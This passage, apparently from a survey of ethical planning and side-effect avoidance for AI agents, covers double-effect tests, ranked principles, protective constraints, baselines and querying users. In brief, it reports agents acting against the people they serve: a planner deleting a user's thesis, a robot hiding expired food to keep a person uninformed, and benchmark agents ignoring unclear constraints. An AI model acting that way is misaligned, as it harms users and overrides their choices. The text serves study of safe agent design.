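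The disk example has the same problem. Suppose losing the thesis is worth −3, getting below 90% is worth 5, and everything else, including the act of deleting, is worth 0. In the original model, delete-thesis-at-94 has below-90 and the loss of the thesis as separate effects. If the loss is removed from those effects, the action still makes below-90 true, so the loss is a side effect. The total is 2, and double effect permits the plan. In a second model, deleting only removes files, and an automatic event then calculates disk usage from whatever is left. If the loss is removed here, the disk stays at 94%, so the loss is a means and the plan is impermissible. Both models predict the same state after every action, so testing them against a real disk can't show which one to use.

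Permitting the deletion is also odd because the agent could have deleted the cache and the logs for a total of 5. Lindner and colleagues' definition of double effect requires only a positive total, not the best one available. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, add a clause that should forbid the deletion. If an action has bad effects, the agent must wish that it didn't have to perform the action, which they take to mean that the action is unavoidable.

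Lindner and colleagues also found that a plan can pass the do-no-harm test and fail the supposedly more tolerant test for instrumental harm. In their example, an action makes both a neutral fact p and a harm h true. An event then achieves the goal if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true regardless. Deleting h from the action's effects leaves only p true when the event occurs, so the goal fails and h counts as a means. The plan still passes the do-no-harm test because the harm would have happened even if the agent had done nothing.

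### The house that would not evacuate

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a case of this kind that surprised the people who built the system. The builders had applied a similar double-effect test to a smart home that controls the lights and can try to evacuate the occupants. In this case, there is a fire at night. People being safe is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity.

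The occupants can leave only if they can see, and they can see only if the lights are on. This makes a bad fact, the lights being on, a means to a good one, so the test rules out the evacuation despite its total of 9. This condition applies regardless of the size of the harm. Under Dennis and Fisher's definitions, the plan also fails because the model lists the lights being on as an intended result of switching them on, and an intended result must not be bad.

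The designers couldn't agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes the lights themselves neutral and removes both objections. They conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve the values in advance, since every line of this model looked reasonable. This seems right, and it applies to any test that depends on hand-assigned numbers. The designers noticed the mistake because everyone knows what a house should do in a fire, but they might have missed it if the right answer had been less obvious.

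### How hard the tests are

A program applies the deontological test just by looking up the value of each action, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. The test is fast because somebody has already done the moral reasoning and labelled the actions. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) similarly argues that a rule-following agent can act in constant time if it has stored the right rule for every possible input, which is immensely hard to arrange in practice.

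Checking whether a plan satisfies do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete. A program can prove a plan impermissible with a single set of omitted actions that exposes the violation, and it can check that set quickly. Proving the plan permissible may require ruling out every possible set of omissions, and a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because they require comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done.

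### An aircraft with ranked principles

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) avoid choosing between moral theories by giving the agent a ranked list of principles. For an uncrewed civilian aircraft, harming people ranks as worst, then harming animals, then damaging the aircraft, then damaging property. The agent counts a principle as violated whether it causes the harm or allows it.

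*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype agent that normally follows stored plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no stored plan applies, or those it has tried have failed, it gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each with the principles it might violate. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it chooses the one with fewer violations at that level of seriousness, and if they are still tied, it compares their less serious violations.

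They tried three scenarios. In the first, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off, and a higher rank means a worse violation:

| Option | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damaging itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damaging itself (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Go straight on | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. In the second scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching its turns. The agent turns right, as the rules require, then left, which breaks them, and finally returns to base. In the third, the agent is low on fuel and lands on an empty public road rather than in a field with people in it or one crossed by power lines.

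The ranking is crude because it records which principles a plan might violate, but not how badly or how probably, so a slight risk to one person counts the same as near-certain death for five. On the footbridge, both options violate "do not harm people", and an agent with only that principle would be indifferent between them. Lindner and colleagues also point out that this approach doesn't distinguish harm used as a means from other harm.

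### What the proof covers

Because the ranking is simple, a program can verify how the agent uses it. A model checker tests whether a property holds in every possible execution of a program. For the head-on encounter, Dennis and colleagues let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so that any manoeuvre could succeed or fail. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, every plan it hadn't yet tried violated one at least as serious. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check, over 54 states of the model.

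This proof covers the agent's choice among the available plans. It doesn't establish that the planner found the best options or labelled them correctly, and the prototype had no general planner, only options written by hand for each scenario. The 2013 paper's conclusion that the agent will "always make the most ethical choices" is too strong. The 2016 paper claims more carefully that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

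The proof also does not show that the ranking is right. In the text of the 2013 paper, hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4 and damaging the agent's own aircraft has rank 1, but the printed program for the brake failure reverses the ranks. Under the text's convention, an agent with that list would drive straight into the manned aircraft. The reversal is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But if someone copied the reversed list into the property to be proved, the proof would still succeed.

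Concrete scenarios can catch such errors. Dennis and Fisher report that in the 2016 work they checked an emergency landing with every combination of four possible sites, and confirmed that the aircraft would use a public road only if no empty field was available. Such tests compare the ranking with what people want, but only in the cases that somebody thinks of.

### Ranking values over the whole trace

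Apart from the deontological test, all of Lindner and colleagues' definitions count only harm in the final state. They therefore permit an agent to cause a harm that it later heals, unless the modeller adds facts that stay true once a harm has occurred. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, instead write values as LTLf formulas, which cover every step of a plan, and group them into ranked sets. The agent compares two plans at the highest rank where they satisfy different values. One plan is better if, at that rank, it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each satisfies a value that the other doesn't, neither is better.

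In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is □¬dangerous and its second is □¬annoyed. Its goals are to reach its destination and to arrive without delay.

A number called the degree of morality determines where these goals rank. At 3 they come last, so the robot asks instead of sounding its horn. At 2 they rank above the goal of not being annoying, so it sounds the horn unless it is near the theatre. At 1 they come first, so it would sound the horn even there. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to 2 and 3. The restriction protects patients from the horn, but other people in the corridor are protected only if staff do not mark every delivery as urgent.

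Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The agent can explain its choice by naming the values that determined it. The framework assumes a single agent, predictable actions and a known environment, and it is poorly suited to values that come in degrees.

### Letting a language model draft the rules

All these methods require someone to write down the morally relevant facts and their values for each new situation. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The user supplies a planning problem and general principles such as beneficence or privacy, and the model drafts specific rules with reasons for each. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user reviews, and another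 program converts the code into action costs for an ordinary planner.

With one open model, the method successfully generated code 82.2% of the time, which Zhong and colleagues call unexceptional. Code that runs correctly can still attach a cost to the wrong action, so the review matters, but many of the experts in elderly care or firefighting for whom the system is intended can't read planning code. The conversion to costs also brings back the problem with weighted preferences.

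The most useful feature is probably the last page, which shows the plans made with and without the ethical rules side by side. A comparison like this would have exposed the mistake in the smart home if somebody had tried it with a fire at night.

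## Harm that the goal does not mention

A moral test can detect a harm only if somebody has given the harmful fact a negative value. A fact that nobody thought about counts as neutral, so a plan can change it and still pass. Similarly, a goal doesn't constrain facts it doesn't mention. The disk model has ten fluents and the goal {below-90} mentions only one, so if below-90 is true, all 512 combinations of the other nine satisfy the goal equally well.

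A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that isn't part of its goal. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem of stating everything an agent should leave unchanged during a task to the problem of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. Planners handle the second problem with the STRIPS assumption, which is that an action changes only what its description names, but goals have no such convention.

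Planning researchers have usually written the model and the goal together, so the goal covered whatever was in the model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect this to change as programs learn models from data. Whoever states the goal may then not know which fluents exist, or may expect the planner to fill in the rest with common sense, as a colleague would. People also leave out states they wrongly believe are impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

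### Protecting what was true at the start

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint to save their softbot's user from having to foresee every bad plan. Let W₀ be the state at the start, Wⱼ the state after the j-th action and Wₙ the state at the end. C is a condition that may contain variables, and θ replaces those variables with particular things, such as files. For every θ:

- **dont-disturb(C):** if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every j from 1 to n.
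- **restore(C):** if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

A dont-disturb constraint protects a condition throughout the plan, while a restore constraint lets the agent break the condition as long as it holds again at the end. For example, dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ file(f)) requires anything that starts out as a file or on tape to remain one or the other, which protects a document such as a thesis without naming it.

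Both definitions refer to the starting state. Suppose an agent must not disturb the privacy of a user's files, and one of them is already public. The agent doesn't have to hide that file, but it must not expose any others.

This reference to the start also makes every set of dont-disturb constraints consistent, because an agent can obey them all by doing nothing, which leaves each initially true condition true. Even dont-disturb(logs) and dont-disturb(¬logs) are compatible, and together they require the agent to leave the logs as they are. But the constraints □logs and □¬logs contradict each other, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of □ constraints is consistent.

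However, the constraint does not protect a condition that is false at the start and becomes true later. If a student creates a folder while the agent is running, the constraint allows the agent to delete it, because the folder was neither a file nor on tape at the start. This hardly matters for a five-minute job, but an agent that runs for months would have to update its reference state regularly.

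When instructions conflict, dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. The agent should therefore carry out a command even if this leaves a file uncompressed that it would normally compress again. (The formal definition of restore is stricter than this example. It excuses the agent only if the goal logically implies ¬C, and a goal that doesn't mention compression implies nothing about it. The planner described below gives up the clean-up anyway.)

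### From an unsafe deletion to a backup

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards, picking a condition it needs, such as below-90, and looking for an action that makes the condition true. Before adding the action to the plan, it compares each effect with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint.

Take the constraint dont-disturb(thesis ∨ thesis-backed-up). The planner considers deleting the thesis, which makes "thesis" false. This breaks the constraint if thesis-backed-up is also false. The planner then has four possible repairs:

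1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. Here the thesis is on the disk at the start, so this repair isn't available.
2. **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition S, and the planner can keep the action by adding the subgoal of making S false first. That would work for a command that deletes a folder only if it is marked as temporary. The command in the example deletes the folder regardless.
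3. **Evade.** The planner can keep the action and ensure that the other half of the constraint is true afterwards. Deleting a folder doesn't affect the tape, so the backup has to exist before the deletion. The planner adds thesis-backed-up as a subgoal and finds the action that copies the folder to tape.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can drop the action and look for another way to get below 90%, such as deleting the cache and the logs.

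Under evasion, the agent plans to back up the thesis and then delete the original, whereas under refusal it leaves the folder on the disk. Both are safe by the definition, which does not rank one above the other.

Each comparison is fast because it takes time proportional to the size of the effect times the size of the constraint. The total search time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, and it may never stop.

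For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. This can miss a plan that satisfies both the goal and the constraint. Suppose the user adds restore(thesis), and in the first phase the planner decides to back up the thesis and delete it. The second phase adds the goal of having the thesis on the disk again, but copying it back would return the disk to 94%. The planner abandons the clean-up, even though deleting the cache and the logs instead would have left the thesis in place. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, because most actions in their domains were easy to reverse. For example, a program that uncompresses a file to search it can compress it again.

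### Inaction, broken eggs and a world that keeps moving

Neither constraint covers the part of Asimov's first law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered adding an argument to their constraints to specify whose behaviour the agent should watch, so that it would clean up after Sam or stop everyone from deleting unsaved files. But they noted that the agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy away his work while he is still using it. They also thought that users would probably find such an agent extremely annoying, and that without complete information it might reject useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers.

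Another difficulty is that a plan may need to use up resources. Making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, but neither primitive can express "break as few as possible". Weld and Etzioni suggest a third constraint, min-consume, but satisfying it might require the agent to examine every plan that achieves the goal.

They thought the most important assumptions to weaken were complete information and a world in which only the agent acts. They also doubted whether their two primitives were the right way to represent harm. A more practical problem is that somebody still has to choose C, and a constraint about files does not protect a running simulation, a calendar or a colleague's login.

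### Side effects without a list of protected facts

Klassen and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, don't ask the user for protected facts. They start from what a plan changes, and then from what it prevents others from doing. They define three kinds of side effect:

- A **fluent side effect** is a fluent outside the goal whose value at the end of the plan differs from its value at the start.
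- A **goal side effect** occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal from the initial state by its own actions, but can't achieve it from the state that the plan leaves behind.
- A **policy side effect** occurs when another agent's policy, a rule that tells it what to do in each state, would have reached a goal before the plan but doesn't afterwards.

To apply these to the disk, suppose a student wants to print the thesis and an auditor wants to read the old logs. The student's policy is to open the folder in its usual place and print it, although she could also copy it back from tape. The auditor's policy is to open the logs.

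| Plan | Fluents changed | Goals blocked | Policies broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | 3 (used-94, used-88, thesis) | 1 (student) | 1 (student) |
| Delete the cache and the logs | 4 (used-94, used-88, cache, logs) | 1 (auditor) | 1 (auditor) |
| Back up the thesis, then delete it | 4 (used-94, used-88, thesis, thesis-backed-up) | 0 | 1 (student) |

Minimising the number of changed fluents selects the plan that destroys the thesis. Losing the thesis counts as one change, as does losing the cache or making a backup. A designer could fix this by weighting the fluents, but would have to know in advance which ones matter.

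Counting blocked goals gives a better answer. The agent receives a set H of pairs, each consisting of a possible goal Ĝ and an agent i who might pursue it, together with a weight w for each pair. The score of a plan is the total weight of the goals that it blocks:

score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i), summed over the pairs in H for which i can no longer achieve Ĝ after π.

With all weights equal to 1, backing up the thesis before deleting it gets the best possible score of 0. It still breaks the student's policy, because the folder is no longer in its usual place. A plan that blocks a goal breaks every policy that would have reached that goal, but a plan can break a policy without blocking the goal.

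### Turning side effects into costs

An ordinary planner can't minimise side effects directly, but many planners can search for the cheapest plan when actions have costs. Klassen and colleagues therefore translate each problem into a new one in which side effects cost something. For changed fluents, the translation works as follows:

1. It adds an action called *end*, which the agent can take only when the goal G is true. After *end*, none of the original actions are available.
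2. For each fluent f outside G, it adds two bookkeeping actions. One is free and requires f to have its original value. The other costs 1 and requires f to have changed.
3. Either action makes a new fluent, noted-f, true. The new goal requires noted-f for every f.

The planner must account for every fluent, and doing so has zero cost only if the fluent hasn't changed. The disk problem has nine fluents to account for, and its optimal plan has a cost of 3.

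Policies need a more complex test. Suppose the other agent's plan is a₁, …, aₘ. For every k from 0 to m, the translation works backwards from that agent's goal to compute what must be true for the last k actions to achieve it. If at least one of these conditions holds, the planner can use the bookkeeping action that carries no penalty. Otherwise the plan incurs a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

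To protect goals, the planner has to plan for every agent whose goal is listed in H. Once the acting agent has reached G, a *clone* action saves a copy of the state. For each pair in H, the planner then resets the world to the saved copy and tries to reach that agent's goal using that agent's actions. If it gives up, the pair's weight is added as a penalty. The overall plan with the lowest total penalty therefore begins with the steps to G that block these goals the least. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, prove that all three translations are correct.

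### The leaking truck

In the main test, a robot truck has to drive to a factory across a grid that it shares with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

In 0.5 seconds, ordinary planning produced a plan that changed 17 fluents and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising the number of changed fluents reduced it to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Planning to protect the animals' goals took 38 seconds and left only one blocked. Klassen and colleagues illustrate one such plan, in which the truck cleans the cells that let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to change its planned route.

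They also adapted three standard planning problems, whose agents are aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles (which nobody can stand on once painted), and hoists storing crates.

| Problem | Goals blocked, ordinary plan | Goals blocked, fewest changes | Goals blocked, goals protected | Planning time in seconds, ordinary and goals protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 and 38.0 |
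| Aircraft (three problems) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4–0.5 and 23.3–26.3 |
| Tiles a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 56.4 |
| Tiles b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 54.6 |
| Tiles c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 97.2 |
| Crates a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 14.1–15.5 |
| Crates c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 16.2 |

In seven of the ten problems the ordinary plan blocked no goals, so there was nothing to improve. In tiles a, as in the disk example, minimising changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open, even though it reduced the number of changed fluents from 6 to 2. Protecting policies helped more often, reducing the number of broken policies from 8 to 1 in tiles c and from 4 to 0 in tiles a, though only from 4 to 3 in one of the aircraft problems.

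These tests were small, each with two to four goals chosen by hand. Some of the extra planning time may also come from the different planner that the goal-protecting version needed. But the method clearly scales badly with irrelevant detail. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in crates c without changing the task, translating the problem took 48.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

The score also accounts for only one step ahead. After the agent backs up the thesis to tape and deletes the original, the student can restore it, and another user who wants to reuse the tape can do so. Each goal is achievable on its own, so neither adds to the score. But if the other user reuses the tape first, the student can no longer restore the thesis.

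### Compared with what?

Measuring change from the initial state makes sense when only the agent acts. If people also act, an agent that minimises this change will try to prevent the changes they make. An agent that tries to preserve options has a similar incentive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person eating a meal. Once the food is gone, no future task can involve it, so an agent that gains from keeping tasks possible has a reason to take the food away.

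Krakovna and colleagues' agent learns from numerical rewards, and receives an extra reward for the future tasks that it could still complete. Each task is to reach some state. If the agent needs n steps to get there, the task adds γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, and an unreachable state adds nothing. To remove the incentive to interfere, they introduce a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, that represents what happens by default. If an agent that had followed the baseline from the start would now need n′ steps, the task adds only the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. When the person eats the meal by default, tasks that need the food add nothing whatever the agent does.

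They prove that in an environment without chance events, following the baseline policy then earns at least as much extra reward as any other policy, so the agent never gains by interfering. On small grid worlds, their method avoided both side effects and interference. An agent that got extra reward only for being able to return to the starting state did worse when the task itself required an irreversible action. After an agent breaks an egg, for example, it can no longer return to the starting state, so this reward gives it no reason to avoid further damage such as setting the kitchen on fire.

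When the baseline begins also matters. Suppose a robot has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Some earlier methods restart the baseline at every step, comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. They penalise the robot for opening the door, which it has to do anyway. But once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the robot has no incentive to close it. A baseline that runs from the beginning still compares the outcome with a closed door and an unbroken vase.

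"Doing nothing" can be hard to define for an agent with routine duties. If the disk agent also runs the nightly backups, a baseline in which it is switched off has no backups, so letting them lapse doesn't count as a side effect. A better baseline for that agent might be its normal routine without the new task. Krakovna and colleagues leave this choice open. They also accept that harm that happens by default isn't the agent's side effect, so a baseline doesn't solve the problem of inaction that troubled Weld and Etzioni.

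The designer must also decide how heavily side effects should count against the task. Attainable utility preservation, a related method, penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a set of other objectives, and multiplies the penalty by a fixed weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent operates, which yields a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. This seems useful for frequent, minor harms, such as clearing a cache that someone still needed, but a low rate is less reassuring when a single violation can destroy the only copy of a thesis.

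### Who counts as affected

An agent that preserves only its own options can still obstruct other agents. Klassen and colleagues describe a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can reach the object later but shorter agents can't. They therefore test whether each goal can be achieved using the actions of the agent who might pursue it.

But the test covers only the goals in H. If the administrator lists the auditor and forgets the student, deleting the thesis scores 0. Klassen and colleagues also warn that an agent may disrupt unlisted goals more in order to protect the listed ones. On the disk, an agent given only the auditor's goal has a reason to delete the thesis instead of the logs.

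Similarly, the weights could represent either likelihood or importance. If they represent how likely each goal is to come next, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to obstruct the next person, and the goal of a student who prints her thesis once a year has very little weight. If they represent importance, her goal may have the most weight. The planner can't choose between these meanings, and the choice determines whom the agent inconveniences.

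### What other people know

An agent can obstruct people just by changing what they know. Suppose the disk agent moves the thesis to tape and doesn't tell the student. She could still restore it, but if she doesn't know the tape exists, she may start rewriting the thesis from memory.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes how an agent pursuing its goal can also change what people know or believe. Such a side effect can leave someone with a false belief, such as that a cake is still in the fridge, or without knowledge they need, such as a password that has been changed. True beliefs can also do harm. If a virtual assistant tells Bob that the mall is open but not that there is a pandemic, he may go there and get infected.

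In one experiment, a robot cooks in a kitchen that a person uses afterwards. The person can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't watch the robot work. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward based on how well the person can be expected to do, given the state of the kitchen and what the person has observed. The experiment compares this robot with one that has no such reward and one that assumes the person can see everything.

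The robot without the extra reward put all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard. A person looking for dishes then had to take 7 extra steps, and a person who checked only one cupboard never found them. The robot that assumed the person could see where everything was put it all in the other cupboard, because that was fewer steps away for somebody who knew where to look. Only the robot that considered the person's beliefs put each item back in its original place, which took it 4 extra steps. It also walked around a "wet floor" sign that the other two knocked over.

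In the last experiment, a cupboard contained expired food, and the person couldn't tell that it had expired. The robot closed the door so that the person wouldn't find and eat it. This kept the person from getting ill, but many people would rather be told about the food. The method penalises a false belief or a gap in someone's knowledge only if it leads to a worse outcome, so it allows the robot to keep people ignorant for their own good. The experiments also relied on human policies that the researchers wrote by hand, which a real robot would have to learn.

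### Asking the user

The agent can ask the user which changes matter instead of guessing. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure it may change. The agent treats every feature in the third group as forbidden until the user answers.

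A robot doesn't need to ask its user about every feature it might change. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a carpet. Three slower routes all go through the same door, and two of these also require moving a box, a different one on each route. The robot doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, any of three boxes or either of two doors. It would never choose a route that changes the third box or the other door, whatever the user said about the rest, so it needs to consider asking only about the remaining four features.

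If the agent may ask only one question, about k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's regret is the value the agent could have had by asking a better question, minus the value of the best plan it can safely follow after the answer. The agent calculates each question's maximum regret over everything the user might want.

On the disk, suppose the agent has permission to free the space by compressing old videos, which takes 100 minutes. Deleting the thesis would take 1 minute, and deleting the cache and the logs would take 2 in total. The agent doesn't know whether it may delete any of these three items, and it can ask about two:

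- If it asks about the cache and the logs, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the deletion of the thesis. The agent spends 100 minutes instead of 1, a regret of 99.
- If it asks about the thesis and either of the other items, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the cache and the logs. The agent spends 100 minutes instead of 2, a regret of 98.

So the agent asks about the thesis and, say, the cache. Almost any user would refuse the first, and permission to delete the cache is useless on its own. The question is poor because the criterion ignores how likely each answer is. Asking it is still safe, since the agent changes nothing without permission. In simulations with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm always found the question with the smallest maximum regret. A simpler heuristic often did as well when the robot could ask about only one or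 two features, but it fell behind when there were more ways to choose the question. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

Sometimes an agent knows of no safe plan. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, aim to have the agent ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

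Permission for a single feature can't cover harm that depends on repetition. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians, which people may tolerate once but not at every puddle. Their agent learns a small automaton from whole journeys labelled by how bad the side effects were, and uses it to predict the label for a new journey. It then plans over pairs of world states and automaton states, much as a planner does with a temporal formula. The user sets how much performance the agent may give up to avoid the harm. Somebody has to observe the harm and label it before the agent can learn to avoid it.

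All this assumes the agent recognises that its instructions are incomplete. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents built on language models with parts of their instructions removed or made ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for the information they needed. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with them fell by 73.0 points. Most agents evidently finished the job anyway, as the planner did when it deleted the thesis.

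*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that tries to focus its questions on features its user left underspecified. The robot starts with an estimate of which features those are, asks the user to compare options that differ in them, and explains what to look at. In simulations and a user study, it learned what people wanted faster than a robot using a standard method of asking for preferences. But the robot doesn't revise the earlier step that produces the estimate, so if that step overlooks a feature, the robot's questions will direct the user's attention elsewhere.

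## What the world model leaves out

All the earlier methods share the weakness of a robot that asks about the wrong features, because each relies on a description of the world that somebody wrote or a program learned. The theorem in the first section, for example, requires every action description to be accurate. This is hard because a description must correctly specify what the action leaves unchanged, what it changes indirectly and what could stop it from working. In knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts so that a program can reason with them, these difficulties are called the frame, ramification and qualification problems, respectively.

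### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem in 1969 while trying to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up their number in the phone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their axioms didn't imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They could add a statement that the caller did, but a model with n actions and m fluents might need mn such statements. The disk model has eleven actions and ten fluents, so it could need up to 110, most of them as trivial as "deleting the cache doesn't erase the logs".

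STRIPS avoids these statements by copying every unlisted fact into the next state. This works if the planner has a complete list of the facts that hold, but not if it has to reason without knowing whether, for example, a tape already exists. Logicians wanted a solution that a theorem prover could use in such cases, and one idea was to assume that as little as possible changes.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this assumption can fail. In a disk version of their example, the agent marks the thesis folder as temporary, waits a minute and then runs a purge that deletes the folder only if it is marked. The folder should be gone, but in another possible history the mark vanishes during the wait and the folder survives. Each history contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they are, so minimising change alone doesn't determine which one happens.

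Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, gave each fluent a single "successor state axiom", which specifies exactly when the fluent is true after any action. If do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, the axiom for a fluent F has the form

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F true, and γ⁻ every way it can make F false. For "backed up", with f standing for a file, the axiom might be

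backed-up(f, do(a, s)) ↔ a = back-up(f) ∨ (backed-up(f, s) ∧ a ≠ wipe-tape).

In words, a file has a backup after an action if the action backed it up, or if it already had a backup and the action didn't wipe the tape. A model with ten fluents needs ten of these axioms, one for each fluent.

A program can use them to work backwards from the end of a plan. Suppose the agent backs up the thesis and then deletes the cache. Deleting the cache neither makes a backup nor wipes the tape, so the thesis has a backup at the end exactly if it had one a step earlier. It did, because the action before the deletion was back-up(thesis).

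Reiter's subtitle calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)". In its basic form, the solution requires actions to have predictable effects and no indirect ones. It also requires γ⁺ and γ⁻ to be complete. Suppose the office buys a drive that reuses its oldest tape when it runs out of space, and nobody updates the axiom. The program can still validly prove that the thesis has a backup after the drive has overwritten it. The axiom can also fail when the student writes another chapter. If "backed up" means that the tape holds the current version, the axiom also needs the condition a ≠ edit(f), although the agent never edits anything.

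Logicians therefore know how to state compactly what stays the same in models of this kind. Judging whether the list includes everything that can change a fact requires knowledge of the office, which no logic can supply.

### Effects nobody listed

Suppose the print program opens the thesis through a link, a small file that holds only the folder's location. Deleting the folder breaks the link. But the delete actions in the first section don't mention any link, so under the STRIPS assumption the link still works in the predicted state. A planner with the constraint □link-works would therefore accept a plan that breaks the link.

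The modeller could add the broken link to the effects of every action that deletes, moves or renames the folder, and do the same for every other link on the disk. It is shorter to state the dependence once, as a general law:

link-works(l, s) → exists(target(l), s).

The trouble is that this law doesn't determine what happens when someone deletes the target. The link might break. Or the deletion might be impossible while the link exists, as in databases that refuse to delete a record that other records point to. Both outcomes keep the law true, so the modeller has to add which one applies. Researchers have developed procedures that then compile such laws into successor state axioms, for example

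link-works(l, do(a, s)) ↔ a = repair(l) ∨ (link-works(l, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(target(l))).

With this axiom, the planner rejects the plan. Compiling is fairly easy when influences run in one direction and harder when they form loops.

None of these procedures can find the laws. The broken link might make an overnight print job fail, so the examiner gets no thesis and the student misses her deadline. Each step is easy to write down once someone thinks of it, but the modeller has to stop somewhere. Since the frame assumption fills every gap with "no change", a missing law leads the planner to make a definite but false prediction, when "unknown" would be a better answer.

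### Conditions nobody listed

McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that their phone call could fail for many reasons. Someone might have torn the page out of the phone book or inked over the number, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be out of order. They could add a condition to exclude each case, but they could always think of more cases.

McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river in a small boat to show how hard it is to list every condition an action depends on. Someone might object that the boat could leak or have no oars, and once you rule that out, he could suggest a sea monster. Similarly, a backup needs a drive with power and a tape that has enough room and hasn't been damaged by heat.

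McCarthy's method lets a program assume that the only exceptions are those its facts imply. The modeller writes that a backup succeeds if drive-on ∧ tape-in ∧ ¬ab, where ab ("abnormal") covers everything else that could go wrong. Separate rules make ab true in particular cases, such as when the tape is write-protected. The program takes ab to be false unless its facts force it to be true, so it normally concludes that the backup will succeed. If it learns that the tape is write-protected, it withdraws the conclusion, which ordinary logic never allows after adding a premise. (This is the same style of reasoning that went wrong in the purge example, so it needs care in models where time passes.)

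An agent can therefore act sensibly without an endless list of preconditions, but a proof now depends on a guess. McCarthy describes such conclusions as conjectures that the program's facts include all the relevant ones. A proof that uses ¬ab to show that the thesis is safe holds only if nobody left out a relevant fact.

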